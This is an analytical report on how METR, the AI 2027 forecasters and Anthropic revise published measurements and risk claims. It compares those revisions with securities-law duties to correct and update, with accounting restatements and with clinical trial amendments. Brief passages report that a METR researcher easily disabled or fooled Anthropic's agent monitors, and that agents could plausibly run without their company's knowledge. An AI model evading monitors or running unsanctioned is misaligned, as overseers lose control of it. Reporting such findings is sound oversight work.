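METR released Time Horizon 1.1, its revised measure, on January 29, 2026, ten months after the original. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but human testers had timed only 5 of the 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

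| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. This is a weaker check than it sounds, because those margins allow for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set came from the old one.

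METR's version 1.1 lowered the horizon estimates for the oldest models and raised them for the newest, so progress now looked faster. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the first GPT-4 in version 1.0 and 91 times in version 1.1. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR called this 20% faster progress, but a 20% shorter doubling time means a growth rate about 26% higher (165 ÷ 131 ≈ 1.26). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it is now measuring a slightly different thing. Version 1.1 is therefore mainly a redefinition, though it also corrects some faulty tasks.

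METR handled the change well. It gave the measure a version number, put old and new estimates side by side, and kept both series on its public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But it re-scored only 14 of the 33 models, partly because companies no longer offered some of the others. An evaluator that expects to change its tasks could use a few publicly downloadable models as permanent reference points.

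### A mistake in the curve

On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its own software, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had exaggerated the newest models' horizons. The fix cut some of those horizons by up to 20%. In its change log, METR wrote only that it "corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", without giving the size or direction of the change.

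METR (2026) published those details 17 days later in a research note, where it also looked for other weaknesses. Much of the note concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though these results were better than its real ones, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower. Excluding public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few research tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those research tasks.

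METR concluded that most reasonable alternatives would lower the horizons of recent models, though not beyond its very wide margins of error. That result alone suggests the 12-hour figure was too high. But METR publishes its data, which allowed an outsider to find an error that may have made the horizons too low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so it is safer to quote than any single horizon.

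Even the doubling time needs careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published a further revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task required models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

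The same story says the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023. A version number on a web page doesn't help much if reporters leave it out, so METR could put the version, the period covered and the doubling time in the same sentence, where people are more likely to copy them together.

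### The productivity study

In July 2025, METR published a randomized trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. Reuters, TechCrunch, Fortune and many other outlets covered the trial.

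That August, METR began a larger trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. In February 2026, it announced that the results were unreliable and that it would change the design (METR, 2026). The returning developers had taken 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. If AI saves 5% of the time on seven of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other three, it saves 18.5% overall. But a study would measure a saving of only 5% if developers withheld those three tasks.

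METR still thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025, largely because of its conversations with them, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarized the work soon afterward, made the slightly stronger claim that the new data suggested recent models cause "material acceleration". *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, shows how much the estimate depends on the missing tasks and developers. Assumptions chosen to favor AI raise METR's overall estimate from a speedup of about 6% to about 20%.

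The follow-up is an update, because it concerns newer tools and doesn't show that the 2025 result was wrong. But it may also imply a correction. A participant in the first study wrote in a post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that he had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. If others did the same, the first study also made AI look less useful than it was. He warned that citing the slowdown three months later would be a mistake.

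People kept citing the old result. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* assumes that every reader remembers the slowdown, and its author had only just seen METR's February announcement. Others overcorrected by claiming that the new study had found an 18% productivity boost, and *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) objects to those posts. METR's wording can't have helped, since it reported "a speedup of -18%", which could be read as a slowdown, and gave the old result as 20% in one place and 19% in another.

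METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

Forecasters who use these measurements have to revise when the measurements change. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence during 2027. That November, they added a dated note to the original page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, since someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think superintelligence will probably arrive in 2029 or later.

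A note on the original page is a good way to reach people who follow an old link, but it needs maintenance. One such note's link to the "latest forecasts" still pointed to a January 2026 set after the authors revised their forecasts in April.

| Date | Change in forecast | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | METR's version 1.1, new models, a faster estimated trend |
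| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods using coding speedups and company revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research staff. The last row is hard to compare with the first because the milestone changed.

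In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) listed the switch to version 1.1 first among their reasons for the revision, so part of it came from a new measure rather than from news about AI. They didn't say how large that part was, though they could have run their model on both of METR's series, which were still public, and published the difference. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

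The November revision came five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They said their model had been wrong, offered possible explanations without settling on one, and asked readers to point out mistakes.

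They may still have moved too far. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have been much less unexpected under their model. They also say in their post's title that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", which sounds like vindication. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as their own scenario predicted. They later added a note raising this to about 75% and left the original figure in place.

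Critics had noticed the slower pace early. In August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, while a curve from AI 2027 reached four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right about the curve, since Opus 4.6 managed only a little over an hour the following February. After the November revision, reactions differed. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report had moved many people toward shorter timelines. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that AI 2027 had projected tasks more than 100 times as long as the companies' models could handle at 80% reliability.

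METR's tasks are tidier than real work, as METR says, so some gap was to be expected. But a gap that large is a serious problem for a forecast that treats the tasks and real work as interchangeable. It is less of a problem for the November revision, which relied more on the measured pace of progress.

Forecasters can admit a miss before the deadline. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March 5, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She also reported the margin of error for the Opus 4.6 estimate, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had introduced version 1.1 of its measure two weeks after her prediction, so the number she was forecasting had also changed. Forecasts like hers should state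 which version of a measure will be used to judge them.

### Can a reviewer who has agreed stay independent?

AI 2027 uses METR's numbers, and a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the AI 2027 model. If METR and the AI 2027 forecasters both conclude that AI research will soon be automated, readers should not count that as two independent findings.

METR's reviews of company reports raise a harder problem. In May, October and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's ratings but criticized the evidence for them. If one of those ratings turns out to have been wrong when Anthropic published it, METR will have to admit that its review was wrong too. In the experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, just writing down a first estimate made people neglect information that contradicted it. METR may be prone to the same bias, since it has published its verdicts under its own name.

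METR also needs the companies' cooperation. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, although METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. So far, needing access has not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome results. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and, "with modest effort", disabled or fooled the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

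A reviewer can protect its independence by giving its own reasons for agreeing. In October, METR accepted the "low" rating mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. When a more capable model arrives, METR can reach a different verdict without having been wrong before. Changing its verdict would be harder if it had simply endorsed Anthropic's argument.

That still leaves cases where the reviewer made a mistake. METR could begin each review by saying whether it stands by the last one, and give that job to people who didn't write the earlier review. In its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start running without their company's knowledge, but couldn't withstand a serious effort to shut them down. It expected more robust attempts to become substantially more plausible within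 months, and the next edition could also open by checking whether that had happened.

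## Company earnings guidance and restated accounts

METR revises its measurements to protect its reputation. Publicly traded companies have a further reason to revise what they publish, because investors who lose money on a misleading number can sue. American courts have therefore had to decide which statements a company must correct, and researchers have had thousands of revisions to study.

Many of these companies publish earnings guidance, a forecast of their own profits, usually as a range of earnings per share for the coming quarter or year. In January, a company might forecast $2.00 to $2.20 a share for the year. In April it can confirm, narrow, move or withdraw that range. Hundreds of American companies withdrew their guidance when the pandemic began in 2020. Analysts at banks and brokers adjust their own forecasts in response to these updates, and the share price often moves the same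 day. The company reports its actual earnings early the next year.

Investors can also be hurt when a company does not revise a forecast. In November 1993, the chief accounting officer of Burlington Coat Factory, a clothing retailer, said he was "comfortable" with analysts' estimates of $1.20 to $1.30 a share. By the following September analysts expected $1.37, but the company reported $1.12. According to the Third Circuit's *In re Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation* (1997), the shares fell from $23.25 to $15.75 in a day and to $13.63 by the end of the week, and the first investor sued within a day of the report.

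### Correcting a fact and updating a forecast

American securities law distinguishes corrections from updates, much as AI risk reports need to. If a company's annual report gives last year's profit as $500 million when the true figure was $400 million, the company has to correct it. If the report instead forecasts $125 million for the next quarter and the company earns $100 million, there is nothing to correct, because a different outcome doesn't by itself make a forecast false. Both examples come from *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

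Abbott, a healthcare company, filed its annual report on March 9, 1999. Eight days later, the Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter threatening severe consequences over poor quality control. In November, Abbott agreed to pay a $100 million fine and take 125 products off the market until its quality control improved. Investors argued that it should have corrected the annual report in the meantime. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument because the report could not have described a letter that had not yet been sent. American companies report at fixed intervals, and between reports they generally don't have to disclose good or bad news.

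Abbott won the case, but its share price had fallen enough to suggest that investors expected the affair to cost more than $5 billion. A publisher that wants people to believe its next report should do more than the law requires.

The Seventh Circuit had set out the two duties six years earlier, in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (1995). An investor alleged that Cummins had rushed out redesigned diesel engines, and that its warranty payments in early 1989 were more than 50% higher than in the same months of the previous two years. Meanwhile, Cummins announced that the engines were "coming down on their cost curves". The court held that a company must correct a factual statement within a reasonable time if it discovers that the statement was wrong when made. It refused to recognize a duty to update forecasts, and held that a company could be liable for a forecast only if it made the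 forecast in bad faith or without a reasonable basis.

The judges also noticed that "cost curves" could mean at least four things, not all of which included warranty costs. They would not settle on a meaning in Cummins's favor before anyone had heard the evidence. When an AI developer interprets an ambiguous phrase in its own capability threshold, nobody outside the company has the authority to insist on a different reading.

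The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided the Burlington case, thought a few forecasts could need correcting too. In a hypothetical case, a factory faxes its quarterly sales to headquarters, and the fax is so blurry that managers reasonably read 10,000 units as 100,000. They publish a forecast based on that number, and the correct sales figure arrives by mail weeks later. The court thought the company would probably have to disclose the error, because the information was already wrong when the company made the forecast.

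Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the risk from known weapons is a close match because it was partly a forecast but relied on a mistaken belief about where the company's filters were running. The higher misalignment rating is more like Abbott's letter from the regulator, except for the January incident, which had already happened.

The Third Circuit sees no duty to update an ordinary earnings forecast. If there were one, a company that published a single forecast would have to keep publishing whatever might change it, and companies would respond by forecasting less or by expressing only vague hopes. AI risk reports face the same danger. Developers already prefer to call a risk "very low" rather than give a number, and they would have even less reason to publish a number if they had to defend every delay in changing it.

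Courts disagree about the duty to update and have never settled its scope. *Duties to Correct and Update* (Mendelsohn and Brush, 2015) describes the Chicago court as the major exception, since many other courts consider whether a statement is still "alive" in the minds of reasonable investors. In the Burlington case, the judges left open whether they would have ruled differently if the company had regularly updated its forecasts. They also saw more reason to expect an update when a company announces a fundamental change of course, such as a merger, and then abandons it. The Chicago court limited its ruling to predictions and took no position on statements of a company's intentions.

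These exceptions suggest that people who rely on a promise should get more protection than people who rely on a forecast. Anthropic's old commitment to pause was a statement of intent, and people had good reason to assume it still held until the company said otherwise. A risk report is harder to classify because it covers a stated period, like an annual report, but people keep using the models it describes after that period ends. A developer could reduce the doubt by stating how long it expects each rating to hold and what would lead it to issue an update sooner.

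### The safe harbor and its exceptions

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 contains a safe harbor, a provision that shields companies from private lawsuits over "forward-looking statements" such as earnings guidance. A company can qualify by labeling the statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or misleading. The act also states that the safe harbor itself creates no duty to update forward-looking statements.

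The safe harbor doesn't cover statements of present or past fact, even when they come with cautionary language. A developer's statement that it expects misuse to remain rare is a forecast, while a statement that its filters were running in February is a claim of fact. A risk rating usually combines the two. Lawsuits aside, developers would help readers by separating them, because readers could then see whether the forecast or the factual claim was wrong.

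Congress also excluded initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Investors have no record by which to judge the company's forecasts, and the company has an obvious reason to be optimistic. The company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read before buying. If that document contains a material misstatement when it takes effect, buyers can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

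In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't untrue just because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. "We believe the risk is low" would be such an opinion, and readers would want to know whether the company had investigated the risk enough to know.

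### Warning early

A company that expects a bad quarter can warn investors or wait for the scheduled announcement. *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) studied 93 companies listed on Nasdaq during the 1980s. They disclosed news before about 25% of their large negative surprises, but before fewer than 10% of other announcements. Skinner argued that managers were trying to limit lawsuits and avoid a reputation for hiding problems.

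It is hard to show that early warnings prevent lawsuits. In *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Skinner found that companies issued early disclosures more often in quarters that led to litigation than in other quarters. The warnings didn't necessarily cause the lawsuits, since very bad news makes both more likely. But he found some evidence that companies that disclosed sooner settled for less.

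*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Kasznik and Lev, 1995) examined companies that were about to report large earnings surprises. Half of them disclosed nothing beforehand. Of those facing a large disappointment, fewer than 10% issued a warning that included earnings figures. Companies that warned saw their share prices fall further than silent companies with similar results, counting the falls at both the warning and the earnings announcement.

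This may not be a penalty for candor, because companies may be more likely to warn when they have other bad news besides a poor quarter. Tucker (2010) adjusted for this in *Is Openness Penalized?*. The companies that warned still did worse up to a few days after the earnings announcement, but three months later the two groups had similar returns. In the experiments on weather forecasts and failed replications, people also punished an honest revision less than its publisher might fear.

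The three months matter for an AI developer because, if criticism is harshest in the week after it raises a risk rating, it can infer little from that about how much credibility it will have lost by the next report. But investors also have an earnings figure to help them reconsider, and readers of a risk report may have no similar evidence.

Managers seem to hold back bad news. Suppose a company receives five pieces of good news and five of bad, each worth 1% of its share price. If it releases the good news as it arrives but saves up the bad news and releases it all at once, investors will see five rises of 1% and one fall of 5%. *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) looks for this pattern in how share prices reacted to dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. Prices fell more on bad news than they rose on good news, and the paper concludes that managers,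 on average, delay bad news.

The same test would be misleading for catastrophic risk. As the sabotage example showed, an honest estimate of an unlikely danger usually falls slightly and occasionally rises sharply. A few large increases among many small decreases could come from a developer that hides bad news or from one that reports everything promptly. Dated internal records would distinguish the two by showing when staff knew about a problem and when the company published it.

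### Forecasts low enough to beat

Companies can also manage expectations so that an ordinary result looks like good news. Suppose analysts start the year expecting earnings of $1.10 a share, while the company expects $1.00. The company hints at difficulties until analysts lower their forecast to $0.98. It then reports $1.00 and beats the forecast by two cents, even though it earned ten cents a share less than analysts had expected at the start of the year.

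*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) found that analysts' forecasts tended to start too high and end low enough for companies to beat. The pattern was strongest when the company or its insiders were about to sell shares, and so had the most to gain from beating the forecast. This timing is hard to explain if analysts were simply learning, though it doesn't prove that managers steered any particular forecast.

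An AI developer could do something similar by letting people expect a "medium" risk rating and then publishing "low". Readers who compare the rating only with what they expected would miss that the previous rating was "very low". They can avoid this by comparing each new rating with the last published one instead of with the rumors before it.

A record of accurate forecasts makes a company's later forecasts more persuasive. Williams (1996) found that analysts responded more to a manager's forecast if the manager's previous one had been accurate. Hutton and Stocken (2009), in *Prior Forecasting Accuracy and Investor Reaction to Management Earnings Forecasts*, found that share prices also reacted more when a company had a longer and more accurate record. Investors relied more on the next claim because earlier ones had proved accurate, which is almost exactly what this report means by credibility.

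In *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003) found that bad-news forecasts always moved share prices. Good-news forecasts did so only when managers added statements that outsiders could later verify, such as a sales target for a product, rather than just general optimism.

None of the experiments on politicians and scientists tested a revision that served the interests of the person making it. This study comes closest. It suggests that a developer lowering a risk rating, like a company forecasting higher profits, should attach predictions that readers can check before the next report. It might predict that a named outside team will not get past its filters within a month.

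### When the accounts were wrong

A restatement corrects published accounts. American accounting rules treat it separately from other changes, and the categories in those rules are similar to three of the four kinds of revision.

| Kind of revision | Equivalent in accounting | What the company does with earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Error | Restates them |
| Update | Change in an estimate, such as how long a machine will last | Leaves them alone and uses the new estimate from then on |
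| Redefinition | Change in accounting principle | Recalculates them under the new method where practicable, and justifies the method as preferable |
| Withdrawal | None | Not applicable |

The rule in the third row is stricter than anything in the AI developers' policies. A company that changes its accounting method normally has to redo earlier years' results under the new method, so it can't switch to a more flattering one and show only the new results. If the change is voluntary, its auditor must also state in a letter whether the new method is preferable. METR came close to this standard when it published old and new time horizons side by side. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to apply each new version of its research threshold to its earlier models, and an outsider would have had to say whether the new wording was better.

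If a company's board concludes that investors should no longer rely on published accounts because of an error, the company has four business days to file a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The notice must name the affected periods and describe the facts, and the company can't delay it until it has the correct numbers. The auditor can also trigger this process by telling the company that people should no longer rely on an earlier audit report.

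A company can sometimes correct smaller errors without first telling investors to disregard its old accounts. Suppose a company with annual profits of $40 million has overlooked $1 million of costs a year for six years. Each year's error is only 2.5% of profit, perhaps too little to matter, but charging all $6 million to the current year would distort that year's profit by 15%. The company may then revise the old figures the next time it prints them. Accountants call this a "little r" restatement, and one that includes the warning to investors a "Big R".

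Managers would rather find that an error is small. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, noted in 2022 that "little r" restatements had grown from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Errors may have become less serious, but he warned companies not to let their preferences affect how serious they judge an error to be. Anthropic's survey miscount would clearly be a "little r", since it left the rating unchanged. Filters that were off for eleven months are a stronger candidate for the full procedure.

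Investors react much more strongly to misconduct than to mistakes when a company restates its accounts. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The Importance of Distinguishing Errors from Irregularities in Restatement Research*, sorted restatements into honest errors and irregularities, meaning deliberate misreporting. Share prices fell by about 2% on average after an error and about 14% after an irregularity. Around the time of the restatement, roughly half of the companies with irregularities lost their chief executive, compared with fewer than one in ten of those with errors.

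They classified a case as an irregularity if the company used words such as "fraud" or if the case led to certain kinds of investigation. Part of the 14% may therefore be a response to the investigation. The difference is still too large to ignore, and it is consistent with the citation records of scientists, who lost few citations when they reported their own honest errors. For a developer, this means that evidence of an honest mistake, such as logs showing when the filters failed and when staff noticed, would do more to preserve its credibility than a reassuring statement that the company takes safety seriously.

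Companies that deliberately misreport lose far more than they pay in fines. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that the SEC pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Karpoff, Lee and Martin attributed $0.36 of the extra loss to expected legal penalties and $2.71 to lost reputation, as customers, suppliers and lenders offered worse terms.

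The reputational figure is what remained after subtraction, so it includes anything else the method missed. The sample also contains only companies the regulator caught. A large reputational penalty won't deter an AI developer that expects never to be caught, and outsiders are much less likely to catch a misleading risk rating than a false profit figure.

### Anthropic's offering documents

Anthropic became subject to these rules when it filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Its registration statement lists risk factors, the dangers that a company must describe to potential investors. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The risk factors take up 90 pages, according to *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary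 risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

A long filing can obscure a warning as well as give one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. According to commentary on the site The State of AI, describing the risk as Anthropic's own researchers do would have given every hostile lawyer a signed admission, while a milder description would have contradicted what one of its senior alignment researchers had already said publicly.

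Anthropic then revised its statements about its own acceleration twice in fifteen days, as Zinner traces. In October, it warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it amended this to say that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-driven research in its scaling policy. On November 10, it declared the threshold met and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

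The change from "may not identify" to "had not identified" is probably a correction. Unless the lapse happened in the week between the two filings, the October warning presented something that had already happened as a possibility. Courts have struggled with warnings like this. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Securities Class Action* (2017) reports a case in which the court found no duty to disclose an event named in a risk factor because the risk had not materialized. In 2023, the federal appeals court for California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, let investors sue Facebook for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had already materialized. The amendment process exists to allow corrections like Anthropic's, which the company made before selling any shares in the offering.

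The change from "may imminently meet" to "met" is harder to classify. The finding rested partly on forecasts, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The change was an update if new forecasts arrived between November 2 and November 10, but closer to a correction if staff looked again at forecasts they already had.

In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic gave investors its operating loss to the nearest million dollars but described the pace of its research only with the word "imminently". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment also filled in the third quarter's results, with $17.0 billion of revenue and a $567 million operating loss.

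That word could also mean different things to two audiences. People worried about losing control of AI see faster research as a danger, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. An investor could therefore read the sentence as a warning or as a sign that the plan was working. So the finding that bad news is believable because it hurts the company applies only weakly here.

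Many people who follow Anthropic's safety work could have missed the announcement. Zinner found no separate notice of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before, Anthropic had said in a system card that it did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns where the company expects its research to go, but someone who read only the system card would have got the wrong impression. A company that finds a serious error in its accounts has to announce it separately, and a developer could do the same when a threshold is crossed.

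Securities law probably explains the speed of these revisions. A company may let an annual report go out of date, but a prospectus has to be accurate when the company uses it to sell shares, as the Seventh Circuit explained in the Abbott case. Anthropic filed its third amendment on November 17, 22 days after the original, whereas its risk reports are months apart. The shares were priced at $83 and due to start trading two days later, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Now that the sale is over, the law no longer requires the company to keep its disclosures as up to date, and it can mostly return to scheduled reports. It remains to be seen whether it will keep revising its safety claims as quickly when it isn't selling shares.

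### Profits come due and catastrophes may not

Earnings guidance works partly because it can soon be compared with actual results. Burlington published its result less than eleven months after its forecast. Auditors check the annual accounts against shared rules, so a company that overstates its forecast has to make up the shortfall or report it. By contrast, an AI developer can rate a catastrophic risk as "low" for ten years without learning whether it was right. If no catastrophe happens, a true risk of 1 in 1,000 a year looks almost the same as one of 1 in 100, because even the higher risk leaves a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe.

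The research on forecasting records therefore applies only to claims that later events can show to be right or wrong, such as predictions about hacking exercises. Similarly, the restatement studies cover only errors that somebody found.

Investors can also pay less for shares to account for what they don't know. The State of AI argues that the system of risk factors and safe harbors assumes the worst outcome is financial. Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not shareholders, so they would have no shares to sell and no claim under laws that protect people who trade.

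METR's work inside Anthropic is the closest thing to an audit so far, but METR has to judge each developer against terms the developer wrote, rather than against common definitions like those auditors use. If METR decides that a published report no longer holds, it can say so within the limits of its agreement with the company, but it can't trigger a four-day disclosure deadline as an auditor can.

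## Changed plans and corrected results in clinical trials

Each clinical trial team chooses what to measure, so medical researchers can't check every result against the same rules, as auditors do with company profits. Instead, teams publish their choice before the trial starts, and readers can later tell whether they reported what they planned to measure. AI developers who want to change a test or a threshold partway through can learn from this system and from how often it fails.

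### Why trials name their main outcome in advance

Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers compare treated and untreated patients on 14 unrelated outcomes. By the usual standard, each comparison has a 5% chance of appearing to show a real effect through luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. If the researchers could pick their main outcome after seeing the data, they could report a success about half the time.

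Researchers name one or two primary outcomes, which they use to judge whether the treatment worked, and list the others as secondary. They enter both in a public registry that dates every entry. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, opened in 2000. In 2005, an international committee of medical editors began requiring trials to be registered in advance to be considered for publication, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023).

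Even a careful plan may need to change. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a trial whose primary outcome was death from any cause. Its monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would end with too few deaths for a clear answer. The steering committee added a second primary outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart trouble, which was already first on the trial's list of secondary outcomes. The board's analysis was masked, meaning that it did not compare the treatments. A low total number of deaths is almost no guide to which treatment is ahead, so the committee could hardly have chosen the new outcome to suit the result.

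Researchers testing eczema treatments had planned to look for a difference of 3 points on a symptom scale. New evidence from outside the trials suggested that smaller changes were also meaningful, so they aimed to detect a difference of 2.5 points and raised their target from 200 patients per trial to 303. Recruiting more patients made their work harder, which is some reassurance about their motive.

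To amend a trial properly, the team writes a new dated version of the protocol, the document that sets out the plan, and gives its reason for the change. It gets approval from an ethics committee before acting on the change, unless patients are in immediate danger. The team should also record whether anyone involved had seen results by treatment group, because a change made without knowing the results may still be a bad idea, but it can't have been an attempt to rescue a failing drug.

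### What authors have to report about a change

Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized trials. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. Under item 10, authors must report important changes made after the trial began, "including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason". Other items cover the date of registration, where to find the protocol, any planned early looks at the data, and why the trial stopped. Authors must also label each extra analysis as planned in advance or added later.

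Item 10 doesn't mention when the change happened or what the team knew by then. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* does ask for the timing, because a change made after researchers learn who received which treatment carries a different risk of bias. Someone who works only from the one-line checklist could leave the timing out.

The CONSERVE 2021 guideline covers how to report changes to trials disrupted by events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Authors who follow it give a timeline of the changes, describe their effects, and name who planned, reviewed and approved the changes. If trial data influenced a change, they also explain who examined the data and whether those people knew which treatment each patient had received.

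*Research interrupted* (Reid, Molloy and colleagues, 2022) applies the guideline to a trial of in-bed cycling for intensive care patients. The trial had enrolled 197 of its planned 360 patients when it had to stop recruiting in March 2020. The team separated tasks it missed because of the pandemic from those it would have missed anyway, for instance because a patient refused. That was helpful, but the summary of results is more favorable than the details. The team says it attempted 83% of the remaining primary assessments, which is five of six, but it completed only three. It also says it attempted all the treatments in intensive care, but staff attempted cycling on only three of the five days due. A guideline can require authors to describe a disruption, but they still choose how to measure how well they coped.

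### The COMPare project

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals enforce these standards. The team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each report with the plan as it stood before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the trial's authors declared the change.

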